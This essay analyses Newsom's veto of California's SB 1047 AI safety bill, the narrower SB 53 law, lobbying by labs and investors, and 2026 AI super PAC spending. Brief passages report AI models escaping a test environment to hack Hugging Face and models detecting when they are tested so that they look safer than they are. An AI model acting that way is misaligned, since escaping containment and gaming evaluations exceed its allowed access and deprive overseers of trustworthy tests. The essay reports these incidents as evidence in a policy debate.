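Newsom spoke about the bill on 17 September at Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference in San Francisco. He feared a "chilling effect" on AI development, according to Business Insider's *California Gov. Newsom says he's worried about 'chilling effect' of AI bill* (2024). On stage with Marc Benioff, the software company's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child, he said of California's lead, "I want to maintain our dominance. I want to maintain our innovation." He added that he felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns" about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared.

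Newsom had watched two leaders in the field argue about the bill backstage. He told the audience that he had asked himself whether to sign it while one said "absolutely" and the other "absolutely not". The Los Angeles Times reported the exchange without naming them. A few days before the veto, Newsom said the bill had "created its own weather system". He called it one of those rare bills where "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

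Newsom may have been half joking about the pressure he was under, but the remark suggests that he found the decision close and that the veto message may not fully explain it. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, told KQED that few people in Sacramento could predict what the bill would do to the industry, and that with so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have seemed the safer choice. Kousser was speculating, but his account fits Newsom's worry about a chilling effect.

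### The argument in the veto message

Newsom (2024) explained his decision in a letter to the Senate on 29 September. He made four main claims:

- The cost of a model and the computing power used to train it are poor guides to its actual risk.
- Smaller, specialized models may become as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so, and a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security".
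- The bill took no account of whether people used a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
- Regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and keep pace as the technology changes.

He also agreed with Wiener on a good deal. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face "severe consequences". He rejected the argument by OpenAI and several members of Congress that national security risks were not a matter for the state. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

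In his veto message, Newsom left out most of the opponents' best-known complaints, including those about perjury, open-source models, start-ups and companies leaving the state. Business groups had opened their veto request, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), by attacking the bill's liability rules, customer checks and shutdown duty, but he mentioned none of these either. He wrote that the bill might curtail innovation but didn't say which provision would do so.

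### Is size a poor measure of danger?

The best support for Newsom's first two claims came from the experts he appointed on the day of the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) listed several weaknesses of judging models by the computing power used to train them. Different kinds of models need very different amounts, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance. Training computing power also does not measure how many people will use a model or for what. By 2025 developers were improving results by using more computing power when a model answered a question, which a threshold based on training would miss.

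A small, specialized system can be dangerous. In 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery AI system to reward toxicity instead of penalizing it. Within six hours it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known ones. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described this experiment among the risks of AI. SB 1047 would not have covered a system like that because it cost far less than $100 million to train.

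Size has a big practical advantage because a company can estimate it before training a model. Developers can find out what a model is capable of only after training it, and several of SB 1047's duties began before then. Bommasani and colleagues still saw a use for computing thresholds, writing that they may work best as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny.

SB 1047 used size in much this way. The threshold determined which developers had to assess their models, but a developer could release even the largest model if it did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill therefore combined two approaches that Newsom presented as alternatives, first counting computations and then evaluating "the system's actual risks".

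SB 1047 did leave out dangerous small models, but that gap is a better argument for a second law than for vetoing the first. Newsom's warning about a "false sense of security" is also hard to assess. People might wrongly assume that a law about the largest models had dealt with every danger, but they could make the same mistake about any law that covers only part of a problem. Newsom gave no reason to think they would be safer with no law.

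Supporters replied that nobody had asked Wiener to cover small models, which is nearly right. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had pointed out the omission in their March letter, which Newsom's office also received, but they used it as a reason to oppose the bill and did not propose wording to cover those models.

Most of the pressure had been to narrow the bill, and in June Wiener had removed the benchmark test that could have brought in smaller models. Mowshowitz argued after the veto that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader version, which is probably right given Newsom's concern about innovation.

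### Should the rules depend on how people use AI?

Newsom's third claim has a sensible idea behind it. The same model can suggest a recipe or help run a power station, and a mistake matters much more in the power station. If the law regulates uses, a hospital or utility that chooses to rely on AI has to take precautions, while companies with harmless products avoid the paperwork. Midha, Ng and the National Venture Capital Association had all argued for regulating uses or misuse instead of models.

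But this approach fits some dangers much better than others. A regulator can tell a bank how to use AI in loan decisions because the bank is a known business with something to lose. A person trying to make a biological weapon may be using an ordinary chatbot at home, which nobody would classify as a high-risk setting. SB 1047's supporters wanted the developer to find out beforehand whether the model could give that person serious help. Mowshowitz similarly argued that restrictions on use are hard to enforce once a developer has released an unsafe system.

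Newsom also inaccurately wrote that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. The bill's duties applied to the model as a whole, and its tests concerned critical harms. A company that used a covered model to sort its email would have had no duties. Newsom may have meant that a developer would have had to comply even if it intended its model only for simple tasks, but few companies would spend $100 million on computing power for such a model.

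California Compute, an anonymous website that supports the bill, accepted that each of Newsom's objections contained "a kernel of legitimate policy debate" but argued that none justified a veto. That seems fair for his objection about how models are used. This objection is a good reason to have other laws about hiring, lending or medical software, and several were before the Legislature that year. But a model that might help someone kill thousands of people still needs to be tested.

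### Did the bill get ahead of the evidence?

Newsom's call for more evidence holds up better. As a16z and Anthropic had both pointed out, the science of testing models was immature in 2024, and a law that required the wrong precautions might have helped no one. Newsom cited work that might give the state a better basis for regulation, including guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and risk analyses of California's infrastructure.

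But waiting is risky too. Bommasani and colleagues quoted an international scientific report on this "evidence dilemma": precautions based on little evidence may prove unnecessary, but strong evidence may arrive too late to prevent the harm. They thought policymakers should also use forecasts, simulations and comparisons with other industries. They wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

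They also recommended laws that produce evidence, for example by making companies publish information or report accidents. SB 1047's rules on testing, publication and incident reports would have done some of this, so the state would have learned more about the risks than by waiting for companies to volunteer the information. Newsom did not discuss this benefit in his message.

Newsom's argument about keeping pace with technology was weaker. The final bill let the Government Operations Agency revise the size thresholds by regulation, without a new vote in the Legislature. Newsom called adaptability "critical" but did not mention this provision.

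### His record on technology bills

The day before the SB 1047 veto became public, Newsom's office released his veto of a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a human operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. He had vetoed a similar bill in 2023. In his message on the 2024 trucking bill, he said he had offered several amendments, which the bill's supporters had not accepted. He mentioned no such offer in his SB 1047 message, and as late as July Wiener was still hoping for his feedback.

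But Newsom did not always side with technology companies. On stage at Dreamforce, he signed several bills against deceptive deepfakes. That year he also restricted the feeds that social media companies show to children, over the objections of two trade associations. One of them, NetChoice, had sued to block a children's privacy law he signed in 2022. In his veto message, Newsom said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and California Compute counted 17.

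Many of these laws dealt with harms that people could already see, such as faked election videos or children kept awake by their phones. The trucking bills and SB 1047 would have restricted how companies developed or introduced a new technology before most of the feared harm had happened. This pattern makes Newsom's argument about known risks and particular uses more believable, because he seems to have applied the same preference to other bills. But the pattern also fits his stated wish to protect the industry, so we can't tell from his record which mattered more.

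People who dealt with Newsom disagreed about his motives. Lorena Gonzalez, who led the California Labor Federation, told the Los Angeles Times that his favorite word was "innovation" and that he thought even smart regulation slowed things down. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress denied that Newsom was too close to the industry, saying there were "plenty of issues" on which the group wished he had decided differently. Newsom had wealthy technology donors, but his enthusiasm for technology was not new. In his 2013 book *Citizenville*, he wrote that as mayor of San Francisco he was dismayed to learn that Estonia's government was far ahead of his city in using technology.

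Newsom's record stayed mixed the following year. He signed many privacy and AI bills but vetoed six major technology bills that would have given Californians more protection, according to Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2025), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group.

### The working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that several experts would help the state design safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 comments, and released the final report on 17 June.

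Supporters of SB 1047 had reason to worry about Li's appointment, but in the report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular legislation. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish more about their safety practices and outsiders would check their claims. They favored independent evaluations, legal protection for researchers who test models, safeguards for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. SB 1047 had contained versions of most of these. The report does not list who wrote each passage, so it is impossible to tell how much of this came from Li.

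The group also described how much had changed since the veto. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a strong model, R1, with less computing power than such performance used to require, which supported Newsom's point about size. But much of the new evidence supported Wiener's fears about the largest developers. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one test, and the company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Researchers had found that models could often detect when they were being tested, so a test might make a model look safer than it was.

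### SB 53 as a test of his reasons

Wiener used the report as the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The table compares the final version of SB 1047 with the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing costs, plus some large fine-tuning runs | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
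| Responsibility for harm | Developers had to take reasonable care and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk | No such duty or ban; large companies must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down models they controlled | No requirement |
| Audits | An independent audit every year | No requirement, but large companies must describe how they use outside assessors |
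| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only raised the risk of harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; most categories require actual harm |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, including contractors' staff | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |
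| Changing the thresholds | A state agency could do it | The Department of Technology advises, and the Legislature decides |

The biggest difference is liability. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what happens downstream. A company can break the law by hiding its safety plan, ignoring it or lying about it, but the plan does not have to be good enough to prevent a disaster. The limits on whistleblowers are less severe than they look, because other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law.

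On size, SB 53 has the same flaw that Newsom criticized in SB 1047. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also places no duties on small, specialized models. It then adds a second size test based on revenue, although Bommasani and colleagues had specifically warned against general measures of a company's size because small companies can build powerful models. A developer that exceeds the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million has to publish only basic information about its model and report serious incidents, and the $1 million penalty doesn't apply to it.

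SB 53 could eventually cover some models that SB 1047 would not have, because it has no minimum training cost. A large company's model will stay covered even if computing becomes so cheap that training it costs less than $100 million. But omitting the cost minimum does not extend coverage to dangerous models that need little computing power.

The Legislature acknowledged the gap in SB 53 itself, writing that models from smaller companies might pose "significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association also pointed to the gap. They argued that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size", quoted the governor's own experts in support, and said this was consistent with their position on SB 1047. Newsom had used much the same argument to veto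 SB 1047, but he still signed SB 53.

SB 53 does little better on his other objections. Its requirements do not depend on whether a system operates in a high-risk setting. It is also harder to update than SB 1047 would have been, since the Legislature has to pass a new law to change a threshold. Newsom called for "severe consequences" in 2024, but a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that could face it. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, called the law "a step forward" but considered its penalties relatively weak.

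The law fits his call for evidence much better. It follows the report's recommendations on publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, though lawmakers dropped independent audits shortly before the final vote. Newsom could also argue that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light, since covering a harmless model by mistake does little harm if the company only has to publish documents.

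That is probably the best defense of his consistency. But it implies that he cared more about what the bill required of developers than about which models it covered, and he wrote very little about those requirements in his veto message. He may also have changed his mind after reading the report, which accepted computing thresholds as a first filter.

Newsom did not clarify this when he signed SB 53. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he credited the experts' report with giving the state a "roadmap" and did not mention SB 1047. The Office of the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), did not mention it either. In the release, Newsom said the new law struck a balance between protecting communities and helping the industry grow. Wiener thanked Newsom's administration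 for "working with us to refine the legislation", so the governor's office helped shape the 2025 bill before it reached his desk.

### Who accepted the narrower law

The companies were also much less hostile this time. Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, arguing that without it, competition could tempt labs to cut back their safety programs. Meta, which had attacked SB 1047, called the new law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn the labs' voluntary commitments into law, and several labs had already promised to do much of what it required.

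In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom on OpenAI's behalf to let developers meet California's requirements by following federal or international rules. SB 53 allows this only for incident reports, and only if the state has approved a federal rule as at least roughly equivalent.

Trade associations still objected to SB 53, but some were more willing to negotiate. The Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had thought SB 1047 could not be fixed, opposed SB 53 "unless amended" and acknowledged that recent changes had improved it.

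a16z remained critical. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, warned that the law risked "squeezing out startups" and entrenching the biggest companies, Fortune reported. This was a weaker argument than it had been in 2024, because a start-up would need more than $500 million in yearly revenue before most of the duties applied. McCune was also concerned that SB 53 would set a precedent for states to write the rules for AI, according to GovTech. The firm had explained that objection a few weeks earlier. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that the Constitution leaves the national AI market to Congress, while states may punish harmful uses within their borders. By that standard, even a modest state law about models goes too far.

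The dispute over stronger rules returned in 2026, this time with OpenAI asking for them. In August, after its models had been involved in cybersecurity incidents, the company called for more regulation in California (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 9 September it endorsed four bills that were awaiting Newsom's decision (Nair, 2026). One would require independent risk assessments and another would set standards for AI auditors, which would bring back a part of SB 1047 that lawmakers had left out of SB 53.

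The incidents also bear on Newsom's argument about where people use AI. OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Newsom could not have known about this in 2024, and the damage was far below the scale of a critical harm under SB 1047. But one of the largest developers was still testing the models when they did it, so rules about how customers use AI in hospitals, banks or power stations would not have applied.

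## Did the investors or the labs count for more in the veto?

The labs and their trade associations probably counted for slightly more than the investors, but the evidence is so thin that one well-documented phone call could reverse that judgment. Governor Newsom's own reluctance to regulate AI explains more of the veto than either group's lobbying does. House Democrats made a veto politically safer. The investors' public campaign drew attention to the bill, but there is no clear sign that it changed Newsom's mind. Private lobbying by donors such as Ron Conway can't be ranked with any confidence, because it may have mattered a great deal while leaving almost no record.

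### Newsom's own reluctance

Newsom's record suggests that he was inclined to refuse from the start. By early June, before most of the lobbying and before the letters from Y Combinator and Meta, he had signaled that he would veto anything that overregulated AI. He also made a similar argument about competitiveness when he rejected limits on self-driving trucks, according to White and Korte, who called the veto one of his "least surprising moves of the year".

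Newsom also had a fiscal motive. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte that no other industry causes such sharp swings in the state's income tax revenue, and that Newsom is "actually quite risk-averse". California had recently gone from a huge budget surplus to a deficit. A governor worried about tax revenue would have hesitated over the bill even if nobody had lobbied him.

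Lobbying may have influenced even his early warning, though. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had sent his office its objections in March, and partners at a16z were criticizing the bill in May.

Newsom had not clearly made up his mind, either. Mowshowitz reported that the bill's chances on Polymarket, a betting site, fell from 46% to 20% on 17 September, the day Newsom spoke at Dreamforce. Before his remarks, bettors had still thought the odds were close to even, despite the investors' summer campaign, OpenAI's letter and Pelosi's statement. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, considered the veto obvious once Newsom had spoken and suspected that too few people were trading for the odds to mean much. The odds are a rough guide at best, but they fit Newsom's own comment that the decision depended on who had called him last, and they suggest that lobbying could still have made a difference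 in September.

### The labs and their trade associations

The Chamber's coalition, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the best-documented contact with the governor's office. All four sent letters to Newsom or his staff between March and August. The investors' clearest equivalent is NVCA's 12 September request for a veto.

The labs' lobbying totals are a poor measure of what they spent on SB 1047. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California from July through September, about 41 times its quarterly average earlier that year. But $9.75 million of that went to two associations that ran ads against bills to make technology companies pay for journalism. The remaining $1 million or so covered all of Google's other lobbying, and its filing listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies. Meta spent nearly $366,000 on all its lobbying in the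 state over the same three months.

Wiener played down Google's lobbying against SB 1047. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told CalMatters, adding that Google had been more active online than in the Capitol. His account is credible because he had just lost his bill and had reason to blame a powerful opponent.

Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September. None of them could sign or veto the bill, and the legislators had already voted on it.

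The Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending about $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, while the American Innovators Network, which a16z backs, reported $40,000. These figures appear in *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter from The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies. They allow only a rough comparison because they are from the year after the veto, but if 2024 was similar, the associations spent much more on ordinary lobbying in the state capital than the investors did.

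Two facts count against giving the labs most of the credit for the veto. The labs were divided, since Anthropic thought the bill would probably do more good than harm and Musk endorsed it. Newsom also showed that same year that he was willing to oppose the big companies when he signed limits on social media feeds for children.

Mowshowitz also looked for signs that the bill threatened the large companies financially. Shares in Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Meta barely moved on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell, or on the first trading day after the veto. Traders apparently thought little was at stake. Share prices are a weak test for Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, but a better one for Nvidia, which sells the chips AI developers need.

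### Cover from House Democrats

Opposition from Pelosi and eight other House Democrats made it easier for Newsom to veto a popular Democratic bill, but he doesn't seem to have taken his reasons from them. Their main argument was that Congress should regulate AI, and he rejected that argument in his veto message.

Pelosi's thanks to Newsom suggest that the two had not coordinated closely. She praised him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", but he had just complained that the bill left small models out. Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, joked that California's Democrats weren't trying very hard to coordinate.

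But Newsom only needed senior Democrats to defend the decision, even if the House members didn't agree with his reasoning, and he had them. Pelosi defended the veto as a victory for small companies. The investors contributed that argument, which a16z and Y Combinator had been making since June and which was much more attractive than calling the veto a victory for Google and Meta.

### The investors' public campaign

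At Dreamforce, Newsom worried about a "chilling effect" on AI, a phrase Garry Tan and a16z had both used in the investors' campaign in June. This is the closest match in wording between the investors and the governor, but it's a stock phrase that lawyers and lobbyists use about all kinds of rules, so he could have picked it up elsewhere.

The campaign helped make the bill famous. Pluribus News wrote that the fight "activated the venture capital industry". But supporters drew attention to the bill too. Fortune (2024) reported that more than a hundred Hollywood stars endorsed it in the week before the veto. The attention may have made Newsom more nervous without making him more likely to sign or veto the bill.

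### Donors and lobbyists

Nobody has published a message, a calendar entry or a witness's account of what Conway or Jason Kinney, a16z's lobbyist, told the governor. The lack of a record is weak evidence either way, because any private lobbying that decided the veto would have taken place in calls and meetings the public never saw.

Capitol Weekly wrote of Conway, "We don't know what impact his input could have" on AI bills. Conway and Newsom both liked technology companies and worried about overregulation, so a veto wouldn't show whether Conway had persuaded Newsom or merely agreed with him.

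The most useful evidence would be Newsom's calendar for September 2024 and his staff's written advice on the bill. If the staff recommended signing and he overruled them after a call from a donor, private access would become the leading explanation for the veto.

### Whose arguments did Newsom use?

The table compares the main points of the veto message with what each group had said earlier.

| Newsom's point | Investors | Labs and trade associations |
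|---|---|---|
| Size is a poor measure of risk | Y Combinator's founders called the threshold arbitrary | The Chamber's coalition said so in March |
| Small models may be just as dangerous | Rarely raised | The Chamber's coalition said so in March |
| Rules should depend on how people use AI | Midha and NVCA | OpenAI, in part, when it suggested that states deal with deepfakes and biased hiring software |
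| Regulation needs better evidence | a16z | Meta and Anthropic |
| The bill might hold back innovation | a16z and Y Combinator | Google |

The Chamber's coalition is the most likely source of Newsom's point about small models. NVCA's argument is the closest match to his point about high-risk uses, but he had been signing bills about particular uses of AI all month. On innovation, Andreessen Horowitz warned in August that the bill would "hinder innovation and investment", but almost every opponent said something similar. Because so many people made the same arguments, a match shows only that Newsom could have heard a point from someone, and he may have thought of some of the points himself.

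Newsom's veto message adopted neither group's central argument. OpenAI wanted regulation left to the federal government, but he wrote that California might well need to act alone. a16z thought existing laws were enough, but he disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve".

### What people said afterwards

White and Korte's reconstruction for Politico is the least partisan account. They wrote that Silicon Valley's leaders and House Democrats "found a willing partner in Newsom", but did not rank the opponents. The article also ran under the headline *How California politics killed a nationally important AI bill*, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Politico* (2024), a post by a nonprofit that condemned the veto. That headline puts less of the blame on Silicon Valley.

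Supporters of the bill mostly blamed lobbying but disagreed about whose. Transformer wrote that a16z "led the campaign against the bill", but its explanation of why Newsom gave in also listed Google, Conway and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Jacobin blamed a "tech industry pressure campaign" as a whole. Lovely called a16z's campaign "extraordinarily successful", but he wrote that before the veto and was referring to the attention and opposition it had stirred up.

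Astral Codex Ten doubted that a16z had the most political clout. It pointed to Conway, Reid Hoffman and Tan, saying such people had been "optimizing for political clout for decades". The blog thought investors with old ties to Newsom counted for more than a16z, the most vocal firm. Conway and Tan are themselves investors, so the blog's doubt about a16z did not mean that the labs mattered more.

Mowshowitz offered worry about innovation, successful lobbying and presidential ambition as possible motives for the veto, but did not choose between them. He did think that Newsom's interest in regulating uses of AI and the choice of Fei-Fei Li as an adviser made it sound as if a16z "did get to Newsom in the end". Newsom's earlier bills explain his interest in regulating uses equally well, and he already knew Li. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quoted, was sure that lobbyists had pressed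 Newsom into the veto, but she did not name any.

Nathan Calvin, whose organization sponsored the bill, told White and Korte that supporters were "up against an industry that's not used to substantive regulations". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Wiener likewise called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations".

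Newsom's allies presented the decision as his own. Jim Wunderman, who leads the Bay Area Council, a business group that includes major technology companies, said Newsom was "trying to push AI forward in California". Bob Salladay, a spokesperson for the governor, said he rejected the idea that the industry was either a friend or an enemy.

Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. For the bill's supporters, blaming powerful lobbyists is less painful than admitting that the governor heard their case and disagreed. Business leaders wouldn't want a veto they welcomed to look like a favor.

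The investors mostly avoided claiming credit. Hoffman and Tan praised or thanked Newsom, and Conway promised to work with him on "a responsible and safe AI regulatory framework". Martin Casado came closest with his remark about driving the conversation, but he meant the public debate, and he hoped academics and technologists would lead it in future. It was Brice who called the campaign a "winning crusade".

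### Would he have signed if one group had stayed out?

If a16z, Y Combinator and Conway had said nothing, Newsom would probably still have vetoed the bill, because he would have had the same worries about innovation and the same letters from the Chamber, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the veto would have been more awkward, because the most visible opponents would have been some of the world's richest companies, trying to avoid safety tests that several of them had already promised to do. Li and other academics could have argued for smaller players, but with far less publicity.

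If the investors had objected but Google, Meta and OpenAI had accepted the bill, it seems more likely that Newsom would have signed it. He would have had less reason to fear a chilling effect on companies that said they could work under the rules, and trade associations that depend on those companies might have objected less.

The closest real comparison is SB 53. The labs were friendlier to it than to SB 1047, a16z was still critical, and Newsom signed it. But Wiener had also dropped liability for harm, which is a large part of why the labs objected less, so it is impossible to separate the effect of friendlier labs from the effect of a weaker bill.

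In New York, a16z and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Hochul did not veto it, and the law takes effect in January 2027. So the two firms' campaigning was not enough to stop that bill. But New York has a different governor and depends much less on the AI industry than California does.

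These comparisons are the main reason for judging that the labs counted slightly more than the investors. They are based on two later bills that differed from SB 1047 in several ways, and they don't account for anything Conway may have told Newsom in private.

### Shared owners

The investors and the labs also overlapped. a16z, Y Combinator and Conway all had stakes in OpenAI, and Sam Altman had run Y Combinator before he led OpenAI. If the veto made OpenAI more valuable, the investors who fought the bill gained too. It's therefore unclear whether any influence Conway had should be credited to the investors or the labs.

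### Leading the Future

In August 2025 some of the same people began jointly funding Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network had raised $100 million from backers including a16z and figures at OpenAI, and that it aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter regulation. Conway was among the first donors.

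Federal filings show that investors and a lab's president funded the same super PAC network, which wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) linked to a report of a second $25 million from Greg Brockman, so the Brockmans' total may be higher.

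The labs were still divided, as they had been over SB 1047. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a rival network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the money not go toward elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies and a few leading donors, but that total includes money from both camps, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation.

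Leading the Future did poorly in the close races of 2026. The table gives its most prominent ones.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a group that promotes data centers | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint | Flint lost |
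| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout won the primary but lost in November |
| Florida's 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz | Moskowitz won |

These figures come from Sataua, except North Carolina's, which comes from Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). White gives a lower figure for the AI money behind Graham, nearly $4.1 million.

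The network's one big success was against Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

After that primary, the AI groups became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million in the bank at the end, according to Stan. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

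A super PAC that supports likely winners can report a high success rate without having changed any result. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White found that crypto and AI groups won every race they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races went to losers. However, much of that money came from the crypto industry, and it was a bad year for Republicans. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that anger about data centers helped them in some key races. Graham and Flint might have lost no matter who funded them.

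The elections show that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans were willing to spend heavily to stop regulation, and that heavy spending often failed once voters could see who was paying. They provide little direct evidence about the veto, because Newsom could not have feared a super PAC that did not exist until eleven months later, and persuading one governor is different from persuading a state's voters.

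a16z has had more success with private access. White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before anyone else outside government when they consider moves that could affect AI companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). Those officials already wanted to help the industry grow, much as Newsom did in 2024, so it is hard to tell how often the firm changes their minds and how often it tells them what they already think.
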